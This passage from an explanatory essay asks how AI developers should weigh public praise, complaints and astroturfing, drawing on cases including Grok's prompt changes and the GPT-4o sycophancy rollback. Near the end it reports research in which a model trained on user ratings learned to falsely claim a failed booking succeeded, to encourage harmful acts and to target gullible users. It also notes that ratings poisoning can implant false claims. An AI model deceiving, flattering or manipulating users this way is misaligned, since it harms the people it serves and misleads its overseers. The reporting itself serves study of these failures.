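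The small poll did better mainly because Ipsos recruits people from a list of postal addresses and gives tablets and internet access to those without internet at home. In one March round, only 21 respondents came from this offline group, but leaving them out moved the estimate half a point further from the truth.

Both large surveys had weighted their answers, counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. The Census survey weighted by education and race, which the Facebook survey did not, but its estimate in late May was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, to roughly copy Facebook's method. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at that time, so most of the difference came from who had answered. *Exploring the big data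 paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a typical sample of 25,000 was less accurate than one with 2,700.

Being small did not make a survey accurate, though. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure. *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that no single number can measure how suitable a survey is for every purpose, and that a survey with a large ρ may still track trends well. The objection is fair in general, and the Facebook survey's organisers had said they meant it for comparing places, times and groups. But this survey also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

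Posts about AI models would probably measure opinion less accurately than either of the large surveys, which invited randomly chosen people and asked everyone the same question. People who post choose to do so themselves, and nobody asks contented users for their opinion.

### Repairing a bad sample

The Xbox poll is good evidence that statistics can sometimes correct a very unrepresentative sample. It collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people in the 45 days before the 2012 election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. The magazine *Literary Digest* made the same kind of mistake in 1936, when it predicted an easy win for Alf Landon, who carried only two states. It had more than two million replies, but they came mainly from its own subscribers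 and from owners of cars and telephones.

Wang and colleagues adjusted the Xbox answers with a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. When people first took part, they had given their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. The researchers divided the electorate into every possible combination of these traits, which made 176,256 cells. Most cells had too few respondents for a reliable average, so a regression model estimated each cell's opinion with the help of similar cells. For an elderly Black woman in Ohio, for example, it drew on the answers of other women, other older people, other Black voters and other Ohioans. The researchers then weighted each cell by its size in the real electorate, which they took from exit polls in 2008:

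estimate = Σ *N*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *N*ⱼ

where *N*ⱼ is the number of voters in cell *j* and *y*ⱼ is the estimated opinion there.

On the day before the election, the adjusted figure for Barack Obama's support was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Even among women aged 65 and over, who must have been rare on Xbox, the method put his support at 49.5%, close to the exit poll's 48.5%. Wang and colleagues published after the result was known, which gave them an advantage over pollsters who had to commit beforehand, but they used only population figures available before the vote.

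The method assumes that, within a cell, the people who answer resemble those who don't. This was plausible for the Xbox poll because party and past vote predict a person's next vote very well. After accounting for those traits, the researchers had little reason to expect a young Republican gamer to vote differently from another young Republican in the same state.

The assumption would usually fail for posts about a chatbot. People mainly post because they are unhappy, and no demographic trait captures that. In the example with a billion users, suppose that in every cell the same share of users is unhappy, and the unhappy are seven times as likely to post as the rest. Then the estimate is 27% in each cell, so the weighted average is also 27%, the same as without reweighting.

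The developer also rarely knows the traits it would need. Posts don't usually include the author's age or education, how often they use the model, or whether they pay for it. The developer might be able to match some posts to customer accounts, but many people who complain under a pseudonym would object.

Reweighting works worst when nobody in a group posts. If no blind users post, the regression will estimate their opinions from those of otherwise similar sighted people, who are unlikely to have noticed that an update made the app unusable with a screen reader.

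### Grok in 2025

xAI's changes to Grok show what can happen when a developer listens to one audience much more than to others. Grok answers questions publicly on X, which Musk also owns, so the people most likely to see and criticise its answers are X users, and Musk is one of the most prominent.

The first change of this kind came in February 2025, just after xAI released Grok 3, when an employee added an instruction to the system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (Jackson, 2025) reports that xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, said the employee had seen "the negative posts on X and thought it would help". Babuschkin also said that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation and that Musk was not involved.

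In June, an X user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Musk called this a "major fail", accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025). Gold reports in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* that the answer had cited government sources, and NPR reports that it was correct. Within days, Musk asked X users to send in "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, to help train the next version. Czopek (2025) found in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Musk had solicited these posts,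 but they came only from people who saw his request and felt like responding.

Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI changed Grok's prompt to tell the model to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them. The previous version, from two months earlier, was milder. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that it warned against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media, and that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. The order of events and Musk's promise to work on the problem are consistent with his driving them, but don't prove it.

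On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day and stopped Grok's public replies in the evening. Many reports blamed that line, but xAI blamed a separate update. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the company said that this update, late on 7 July, had accidentally restored some old instructions for 16 hours. It said it had tested the instructions and found three that caused the behaviour. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The company said these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had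 already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

Tests like these are better evidence than the timing of the weekend update, though outsiders could not check them and xAI had an interest in calling the episode an accident. The two explanations also overlap, since the first of the three old lines closely resembles the new one. If xAI is right about the other two, Grok was adapting to a very narrow audience, whoever was in the thread. Neo-Nazi accounts in some of those threads encouraged it.

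xAI kept changing Grok's prompt afterwards, and The New York Times tested successive versions on 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, so xAI had only partial control over the result. On 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A version of Grok for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which suggests that the slant came mainly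 from the prompt rather than training.

The link between complaint and change is especially close in a case that Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix this by the morning, and the answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. Even without such a change, Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, sometimes looked for Musk's opinion. When someone asked what it thought, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject, according to the xAI statement that Willison quoted.

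Musk owns xAI and may have wanted the same changes even if nobody on X had complained, so public complaints may not fully explain them. He and xAI still chose which complaints to act on. By 8 July other users were complaining that Grok had moved to the right, and a week later xAI restored a prompt of the kind they objected to. The question about political violence is one of fact, so the proper response to the complaint was to check the figures, not to survey a representative sample. No such check can settle what the greatest threat to Western civilisation is, and a model that reports one person's answer as its own will suit only the people who share that answer.

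### One true report

Meng's identity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from posts how many users are unhappy or what most of them want. People who value posts only as warnings can reasonably reply that they don't need to know either. To find a fault, a developer needs one true report that its staff can check, whether or not the person who wrote it is typical.

The February episode, for example, ended after an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all its instructions. The answer included the line about ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump, and the user's post went viral. According to Babuschkin, xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The complaints that led to the instruction and the complaint that got it removed came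 from the same platform, and probably neither group was representative. But anyone could confirm the later complaint by reading the prompt, while the earlier ones showed only that some people disliked what Grok had written about two politicians' honesty.

Even on the alarm view, public reaction reveals a fault only if somebody reports it. Suppose a fault gives 8,000 people a day a bad answer, and one in 10,000 of them posts something that engineers can use. The developer can expect a useful post within a day or two. If the fault occurs only in Turkish and affects 80 people a day, the average wait at the same rate is 125 days, and a developer that doesn't read Turkish posts will miss the report when it comes.

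## Fake and organised reaction

Meng's identity assumes that people post their true opinions. Once people know that developers change models in response to posts, some have a reason to post opinions that nobody holds. A developer facing a sudden wave of protest therefore has to find out whether the people behind it are real and whether someone organised them.

### What counts as astroturfing

An astroturfing campaign hides its organiser so that it looks like spontaneous public opinion. Many things that look suspicious are not astroturfing. For instance, the coalition that asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights was organised, but an Austrian digital rights group led it openly.

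A person who uses 300 accounts to pose as 300 people is astroturfing. Someone who posts hundreds of times under one name is not, because anyone can see that the posts come from one person. Paid five-star reviews are astroturfing if the company keeps the payments secret, but advertising if the reviewers disclose them.

A user who asks a chatbot to write a complaint, perhaps because their English is poor, is sincere even though the chatbot chose the words. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a less obvious case, which it calls "cyborg propaganda". Campaign software writes a different message for each supporter, and the supporters post the messages from their own verified accounts. They are real people and may well agree with what they post. But readers can't see the campaign and take the messages for independent thoughts, so this is astroturfing unless the organiser discloses its role.

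Planning Magazine mentions a British service that uses AI to send a resident's objection to every housing project under review. The resident may sincerely oppose new housing but has probably not looked at most of the projects. A planner therefore learns almost nothing about a particular project from the objection, even though it is made openly and isn't astroturfing.

If 5,000 ChatGPT users sign a petition with identical wording on a website that names the organiser, that is an open campaign. Form letters to US agencies are likewise proper only if the people named really signed them, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). But if a rival of OpenAI had secretly written the petition and paid to promote it, it would be astroturfing even though every signature was genuine. OpenAI should still keep the signatures,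 because the signers deceived nobody, but it should not assume that the protest was spontaneous.

Suppose the rival runs 300 hidden accounts that post screenshots of a chatbot giving bad advice about blood thinners. This is astroturfing even if every screenshot is authentic. The developer should still rerun the prompts, because the fault may be real and dangerous, but it can't infer from 300 accounts that 300 people have encountered it. Astroturfing distorts estimates of how many people have encountered a fault much more than it weakens evidence that the fault exists.

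### Fake comments on net neutrality

The largest documented case is a 2017 consultation by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The FCC had solicited the comments, but anyone could send one under any name, much as anyone can post about a chatbot.

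Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General* that an industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million generating 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. It wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repealing net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, and investigators could not identify the source of another 1.6 million in favour of it.

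About 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules and 8.5 million opposed them, so the two sides' fakes nearly cancelled out. Finding and deleting only the industry's fakes would have left about 13.5 million comments, more than two-thirds of them fake. Removing one side's fake comments can therefore make a count more misleading if the other side has also submitted fakes.

An organiser may not know that its campaign is fake. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America hired six marketing firms to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards. The firms instead made up responses and attached real consumers' names without their consent. The office of New York Attorney General Letitia James found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. Three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million to settle.

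Until recently, it took even less effort to inflate the totals on regulations.gov, the site where many US agencies collect comments. People who attached a file could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a land management consultation, where the total jumped from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, but the site had posted only about 164,000. An aircraft maintenance order for a single Airbus model shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated that number, but they can't think of another explanation. The site's operator removed the question about how many people a file represented from the form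 in September 2026.

### The market for fake reviews

Fake reviews are probably closer to what an AI developer would face, because the people who pay for them want to affect a product's sales. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio joined the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, and followed about 1,500 of the products offered there. A reviewer typically buys the product, gives it five stars and gets a refund from the seller.

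After sellers began buying reviews, their products' average ratings and review counts rose briefly. For a short period, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, which let the researchers separate the effect of the fake reviews from other causes. They concluded that the fakes had substantially increased sales. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that the fakes had led customers to buy products they did not like.

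A chatbot's app store rating can be manipulated in the same way. The larger risk is that fake reviews will mislead the developer, which may read them to decide what to change. Fake praise for a new personality could hide complaints about it for weeks, and a rival could pay for one-star reviews that attack a feature people like.

### From Tay to AI-run accounts

The best-known public attack on a chatbot was against Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Many of the worst posts came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat their words, and Microsoft did not publish how much the bot had learned. The attackers needed little skill, because nobody checked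 users' input before Tay posted its replies.

Today's chatbots don't usually retrain themselves after each conversation, so a developer has time to inspect the data before training on it. Still, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings from a few users can implant false claims in a model trained on those ratings.

AI has also made it easier to fake public reaction. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier argue that the net-neutrality scheme was discovered because it was crude, and they expected AI to produce comments that seemed genuine. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could be done with a "swarm", a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, remember earlier conversations and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. Because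 each account has its own slang and posting rhythm, software that looks for copied text or simultaneous posts may miss the swarm.

Much of *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) is a forecast. It concludes that the components of fully autonomous swarms are emerging but that nobody has yet proved such swarms are in wide use. It also distinguishes swarms from campaigns in which people use AI to run many accounts, which need much less advanced technology.

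A smaller experiment suggests that such accounts are hard to notice. In April 2025, moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had run AI accounts there for several months without telling users. The accounts had posted well over a thousand comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. Complaints about ChatGPT and Claude also appear on Reddit, and a three-sentence post complaining that GPT-5 feels colder is easier to fake than a debate.

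A case from California is closer to ordinary lobbying. In June 2025, the air pollution authority for much of Southern California was considering fees on gas heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, sent through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board usually gets a handful of comments on an item. It rejected the proposal 7 to 5, and insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the members, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. But about 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them opposed to the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

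The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate them. Five replies are too few to settle the matter. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and estimating it to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 replies. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites a similar case in the San Francisco area, where journalists confirmed that at least ten emails were sent in people's names without their consent. Sierra Club supported the Southern California rules, so it had an interest in discrediting the opposition, but the journalists and the authority's staff did their checks independently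 of it.

### Timing and wording

One way to find a hidden campaign is to look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. Bloomberg did this by hand in August 2026 with about 12,000 comments supporting a plan to open American retirement savings to private equity and cryptocurrency. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* recounts that the comments followed five templates, down to the line breaks. They arrived in nearly equal numbers each day from 29 April to 5 May, then stopped. People commenting on their own initiative would be unlikely to keep the same pace through the weekend.

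Some of the named supporters had died before the comments arrived. Bloomberg tried to contact dozens of others, and in five cases people denied that they or a relative had written the comment. The timing and the templates are good evidence of coordination, but they don't show who was responsible. More than two dozen firms and groups that backed the plan told Bloomberg they did not know who was behind the comments.

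For an AI developer, timing is a much weaker clue. OpenAI took GPT-4o away from many people in the same few days, so they complained at about the same time. They also used the same hashtag, quoted each other and repeated phrases from popular posts. Schroeder and colleagues admit that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to tell from coordination by AI. A developer that discarded every burst would discard most honest reactions to its own mistakes.

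When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more real people than fakes. Suppose 2% of 10,000 complaining accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of real people. It flags 190 fake accounts and 490 real ones, so 72% of the accounts it flags belong to real people. If half of the accounts were fake, only 5% of those flagged would be real. The developer doesn't know the share of fakes in advance, so it can't tell from the detector's accuracy alone how much to trust a flag.

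A developer can reduce the errors by checking several kinds of evidence, such as how long an account has existed and whether it posted about anything else before the protest. This takes staff time and still produces predictable errors. Someone who joined X only to protest at losing GPT-4o would have a new account with a single interest, so it could be mistaken for a fake. Software that judges the text might also flag a real person who wrote their post with a chatbot.

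Removing duplicates has a similar drawback. The US Environmental Protection Agency often posts one copy of a form letter to stand for thousands. For one water rule in 2026, regulations.gov showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, and Marcum and Haddad think form letters probably account for much of the difference. One copy is enough to show what the senders argued. But if the agency published only the 2,095 figure, a genuine campaign would look much smaller than it was.

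### Verified use and limits per person

A developer could also count only reactions from people who have used its product. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier tested this kind of restriction by comparing hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only customers who had booked the hotel could. Independent hotels with small owners, which had the most to gain from cheating, had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. Hotels next door to them had a larger share of bad reviews on TripAdvisor. Verification seems to have kept out some fake reviews, both positive and negative.

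The Amazon sellers got around a similar check by having reviewers buy the product. With a free chatbot, an attacker only has to open accounts and ask a few questions. If a subscription is required and costs $20 a month, 10,000 fake subscribers would cost $200,000 for the first month. That is $20 per subscriber, about 40 times what the broadband industry paid per comment. This would deter a prankster, but a rival might still pay it.

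Verification also excludes people with good reason to complain. The woman whom Grok misidentified in July 2025 could be harmed by it whether or not she used it. People who criticise a company under a pseudonym may not want to link the criticism to their account, especially if the account contains conversations about their health. A developer can reasonably ask for proof of use before counting people who want to keep a model, but not before reading a report that the model has defamed someone.

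Limits per person are meant to stop one enthusiast from outweighing everyone else. They work only as well as the developer can tell people apart. A limit of one comment per name would not have stopped the 19-year-old in California, who made up millions of names. A limit per internet address might have, but it would also have blocked many people who share an address in a library, university or office. Checking phone numbers or identity documents is stricter, but it deters people who fear being identified.

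A cap can also undercount a campaign that is honest about its size. If a disability organisation collects complaints from 2,000 members and posts them from its own account, a developer that counts accounts will record one complaint. The developer could instead accept the list of signatures and contact a random sample of the signers. This takes longer than counting, and most people may not reply, as the staff in Southern California discovered.

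### Robust averages

Sometimes a developer needs a single number from public ratings, such as an average for each version of a model. On a scale from one to five stars, if a share ε of the ratings is false, they can move the average by at most 4ε, because no two ratings can differ by more than four stars. When ε is 2%, the limit is 0.08 stars, which may be more than the difference between two versions.

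A robust average reduces the influence of extreme ratings. The simplest is the median, the middle rating when all are sorted. A trimmed mean leaves out, for example, the highest and lowest 10% and averages the rest. An attacker with only 2% of the ratings can rarely move the median.

A patient attacker can do more harm by watching how the result changes and adapting. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study such attacks on systems that keep updating on new feedback. They assume that each new item has a fixed chance of being false, and that the attacker sees the current estimate before choosing the next false item. For simple learning rules, they calculate an upper limit on the long-run harm any such attacker can cause. The developer can then lower that limit by adding random noise to the updates or holding the estimate close to a fixed value.

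Both defences can make the estimate less accurate even when nobody is attacking, so the developer must decide how much accuracy to give up. Bose and colleagues worked out their guarantees for estimating averages and for simple classifiers, and left broader learning systems to future work. A developer could use these guarantees for a rating on a dashboard, but not yet for a whole language model.

Robust averages discount unusual opinions whether or not they are sincere. Suppose 1,000 people rate an update. The 920 sighted users give it four stars, and the 80 blind users give it one because the app no longer works with their screen readers. The ordinary average is 3.76. The median and the trimmed mean are both four, as if no blind users had replied. Eighty hostile accounts giving one star would produce the same ratings, so no formula that uses only the ratings can distinguish the two cases.

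### Agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is designed to withstand one-sided campaigns. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X publishes the algorithm. At its core is a prediction of how user *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the user tends to be, *f*ᵤ is the user's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. The algorithm infers viewpoints from which users tended to agree in the past. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal after allowing for slant, and the basic rule is to show a note if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.40.

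Suppose a developer used the same formula to rank complaints. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the overall average is 0.4, and users fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. A campaign gets 900 people from one camp to endorse a complaint, while 100 people from the other camp rate it and ten of them endorse it. The simple average is 0.91, but the model fits the camps separately, at 1.0 and 0.1, and their midpoint is 0.55. If everyone is equally generous, *i*ₙ is 0.55 − 0.4, or 0.15, and the complaint fails. A complaint endorsed by 85% of each camp has an *i*ₙ of 0.45 and passes, however few people rated it. Anthropic's 2023 experiment similarly required support from both groups of participants.

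This is the most promising defence against sheer numbers, since recruiting another thousand people from the same camp achieves almost nothing. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. Some deserved that, but others failed to attract enough raters from both sides. The system is also open to sabotage. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong and colleagues, 2025) found that a hostile minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that it targeted.

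Many good complaints would never win support across groups. People who did not depend on GPT-4o might see no point in keeping it, and sighted users can't easily judge whether an app works with a screen reader. It makes sense to require broad support before changing how a model answers everyone's political questions, but not before investigating a fault, because a fault can be real even if only one group has noticed it.

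### Reasons and votes

US agencies can avoid many of these problems by treating comments as reasons to assess rather than votes to count, as they are supposed to do. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells the public that "one well supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters". Marcum and Paine point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law on federal rulemaking does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both have reviewed public comments in federal jobs, and they think high totals can hide the few comments with useful information.

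The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, gives more detailed advice. Its 2021 recommendation covers software that removes duplicates and tests that tell people from bots, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). It also encourages agencies to explain which comments would help them most. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* adds that agencies should "welcome" identical comments as a single comment with many signatures. The agency then reads the argument once and still knows how many people signed it.

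Campaigners worry that officials will use such advice as an excuse to ignore the public. Free Press, which campaigns for net neutrality, argued in 2021 that genuine mass comments "must not be treated as the same as fraudulent comments". A writer for the Center for Progressive Reform wants agencies to take mass expressions of preference more seriously, because they show that people are eager to take part in government. They have a point, since an agency can learn from a form letter with 100,000 real signatures that many people care.

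Agencies also have more comments to read. Marcum and Paine count an average of 46,000 published comments a year on federal rules from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few enormous campaigns account for much of the growth. ACUS is now studying how agencies should process comments, including with AI. Its members will consider the results in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

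AI developers can handle reports of faults almost exactly as the agencies do. If 10,000 fake accounts repeat one detailed post about a model refusing a medication question, the repetition gives no further reason to believe the post, but engineers can still check whether it is true, even if a rival wrote it.

AI weakens one part of the approach, because plausible reasons are now almost as easy to produce as votes. An attacker could send 10,000 different arguments instead of 10,000 copies of one. Staff would need more than 330 hours to read them at two minutes each. Software can group similar arguments, but some real complaints will end up in the wrong group or go unread.

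Judging comments by their reasons also favours people who argue well. The NRC advises commenters to support their claims and address trade-offs, which is easier for a trade association than for someone who only knows that a chatbot has become less pleasant to talk to. When people disagree about tone, or about whether to keep an old model, the number who want each option is itself a relevant reason, so a developer that refuses to consider it is leaving out information it needs.

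The largest difference is that agencies answer to courts. An agency that ignores a serious objection risks losing its rule in a lawsuit, so it has to explain its decisions in writing. A developer can say that it weighed everyone's reasons, and nobody can check whether it did. It could partly match this by voluntarily publishing the main arguments it received after a controversial change, with its answer to each.

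Developers have one advantage over agencies: they rarely need posts to measure demand. They can see how many people choose each model, and months of paid use would be much harder for a hidden campaign to fake than posts or signatures.

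## Whether what people praise or protest is good for them

After a developer has ruled out fake reactions and accounted for which users tend to post, it still has to decide what sincere praise or protest is evidence of. Even months of paid use show only that people want a model, which may do them no good.

"Good for users" can mean at least three things. Immediate approval is how someone feels about an answer when they read it, which is roughly what a thumbs-up records. Considered preference is what they would choose after thinking it over, if they had a fair idea of how the model works. Long-term benefit is how their life goes as a result, including their health, their friendships and whether their beliefs are true.

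What people rate highly, what they say they want on reflection, and what is good for them can all differ. Suppose a woman who has quarrelled with her sister tells a chatbot about it every night, and gives a thumbs-up when it says her sister owes her an apology. When she is calm, she says she wants a chatbot that tells her when she is wrong and is available every night. She might be best off ringing her sister and using the chatbot much less, which she would neither have rated highly nor chosen.

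A public post can express immediate approval, if the person wrote it an hour after an update, or a considered preference, if they wrote it after six months of thought. Either way, it is a poor guide to long-term benefit, because people don't know how they would have fared without the model.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Praise from users can be a warning that something is wrong with a model. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times investigation that reported this, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

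OpenAI was then preparing an update to GPT-4o that included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on small groups of users. The users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. HH also generally did well in the company's offline tests.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers found the model slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model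 Spec discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI later said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It edited the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday.

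In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when trials with users go well. Long-term satisfaction is closer to considered preference than a thumbs-up is, but a person can be satisfied for years with something that harms them.

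### Why the trials and the posts disagreed

Private ratings favoured HH and public posts condemned it. This doesn't show that public reaction is the better judge, partly because the ratings and the posts came from different people. The trials covered a small number of users, and the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users". Most people may have liked HH while a few thousand ridiculed it. Nobody seems to have asked the same people for both a private rating and a public opinion.

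The two groups also saw different things, since users in a trial read compliments about their own ideas, while people looking at a screenshot read a compliment to a stranger about soggy cereal. Flattery is probably much easier to recognise when it is aimed at someone else. If so, public posts had an advantage here because they showed the model's answers to people who weren't being flattered.

That advantage is not reliable. In August, #Keep4o protesters publicly demanded the return of GPT-4o, partly for its warmth. After the April complaints, OpenAI removed only the most conspicuous flattery. It went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which Altman's remarks implied was also too sycophantic. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no comparable backlash against GG, although the puzzling emails had begun in the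 month of its release. Allan Brooks's weeks of delusional conversation with ChatGPT came in May, after the rollback.

It is also unclear how much the posts contributed to the decision. OpenAI says that it spent the two days after the release monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". It thanked everyone who had spoken up, but its own testers already had doubts, and usage data may also have shown a problem. The posts gave a quick warning, but OpenAI might have acted without them.

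### What a model can learn from ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how much a reward based on ratings could change a model's behavior. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the model on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

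Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

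The researchers then made just some of the users gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to identify them from their background details and encourage them, while still giving everyone else proper advice.

Some invented figures show how a small group of gullible users can be enough to change what training rewards. Suppose 2% of users are gullible. Sensible advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 50% of gullible ones, while encouragement pleases 10% and 90%. A model that treats everyone alike gets 79.4% approval for sensible advice and 11.6% for encouragement. A model that can tell the groups apart gets 80.2% by encouraging only the gullible users. Training rewards the extra 0.8 points, and anyone watching the average would see a slight improvement.

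Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers had asked for backgrounds that implied gullibility, which real people rarely disclose. However, a chatbot that remembers months of conversation has far more information for identifying gullible users. Public complaints are also unlikely to reveal the problem, because ordinary users never see the harmful answers and gullible users like them.

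### Whether people prefer flattery

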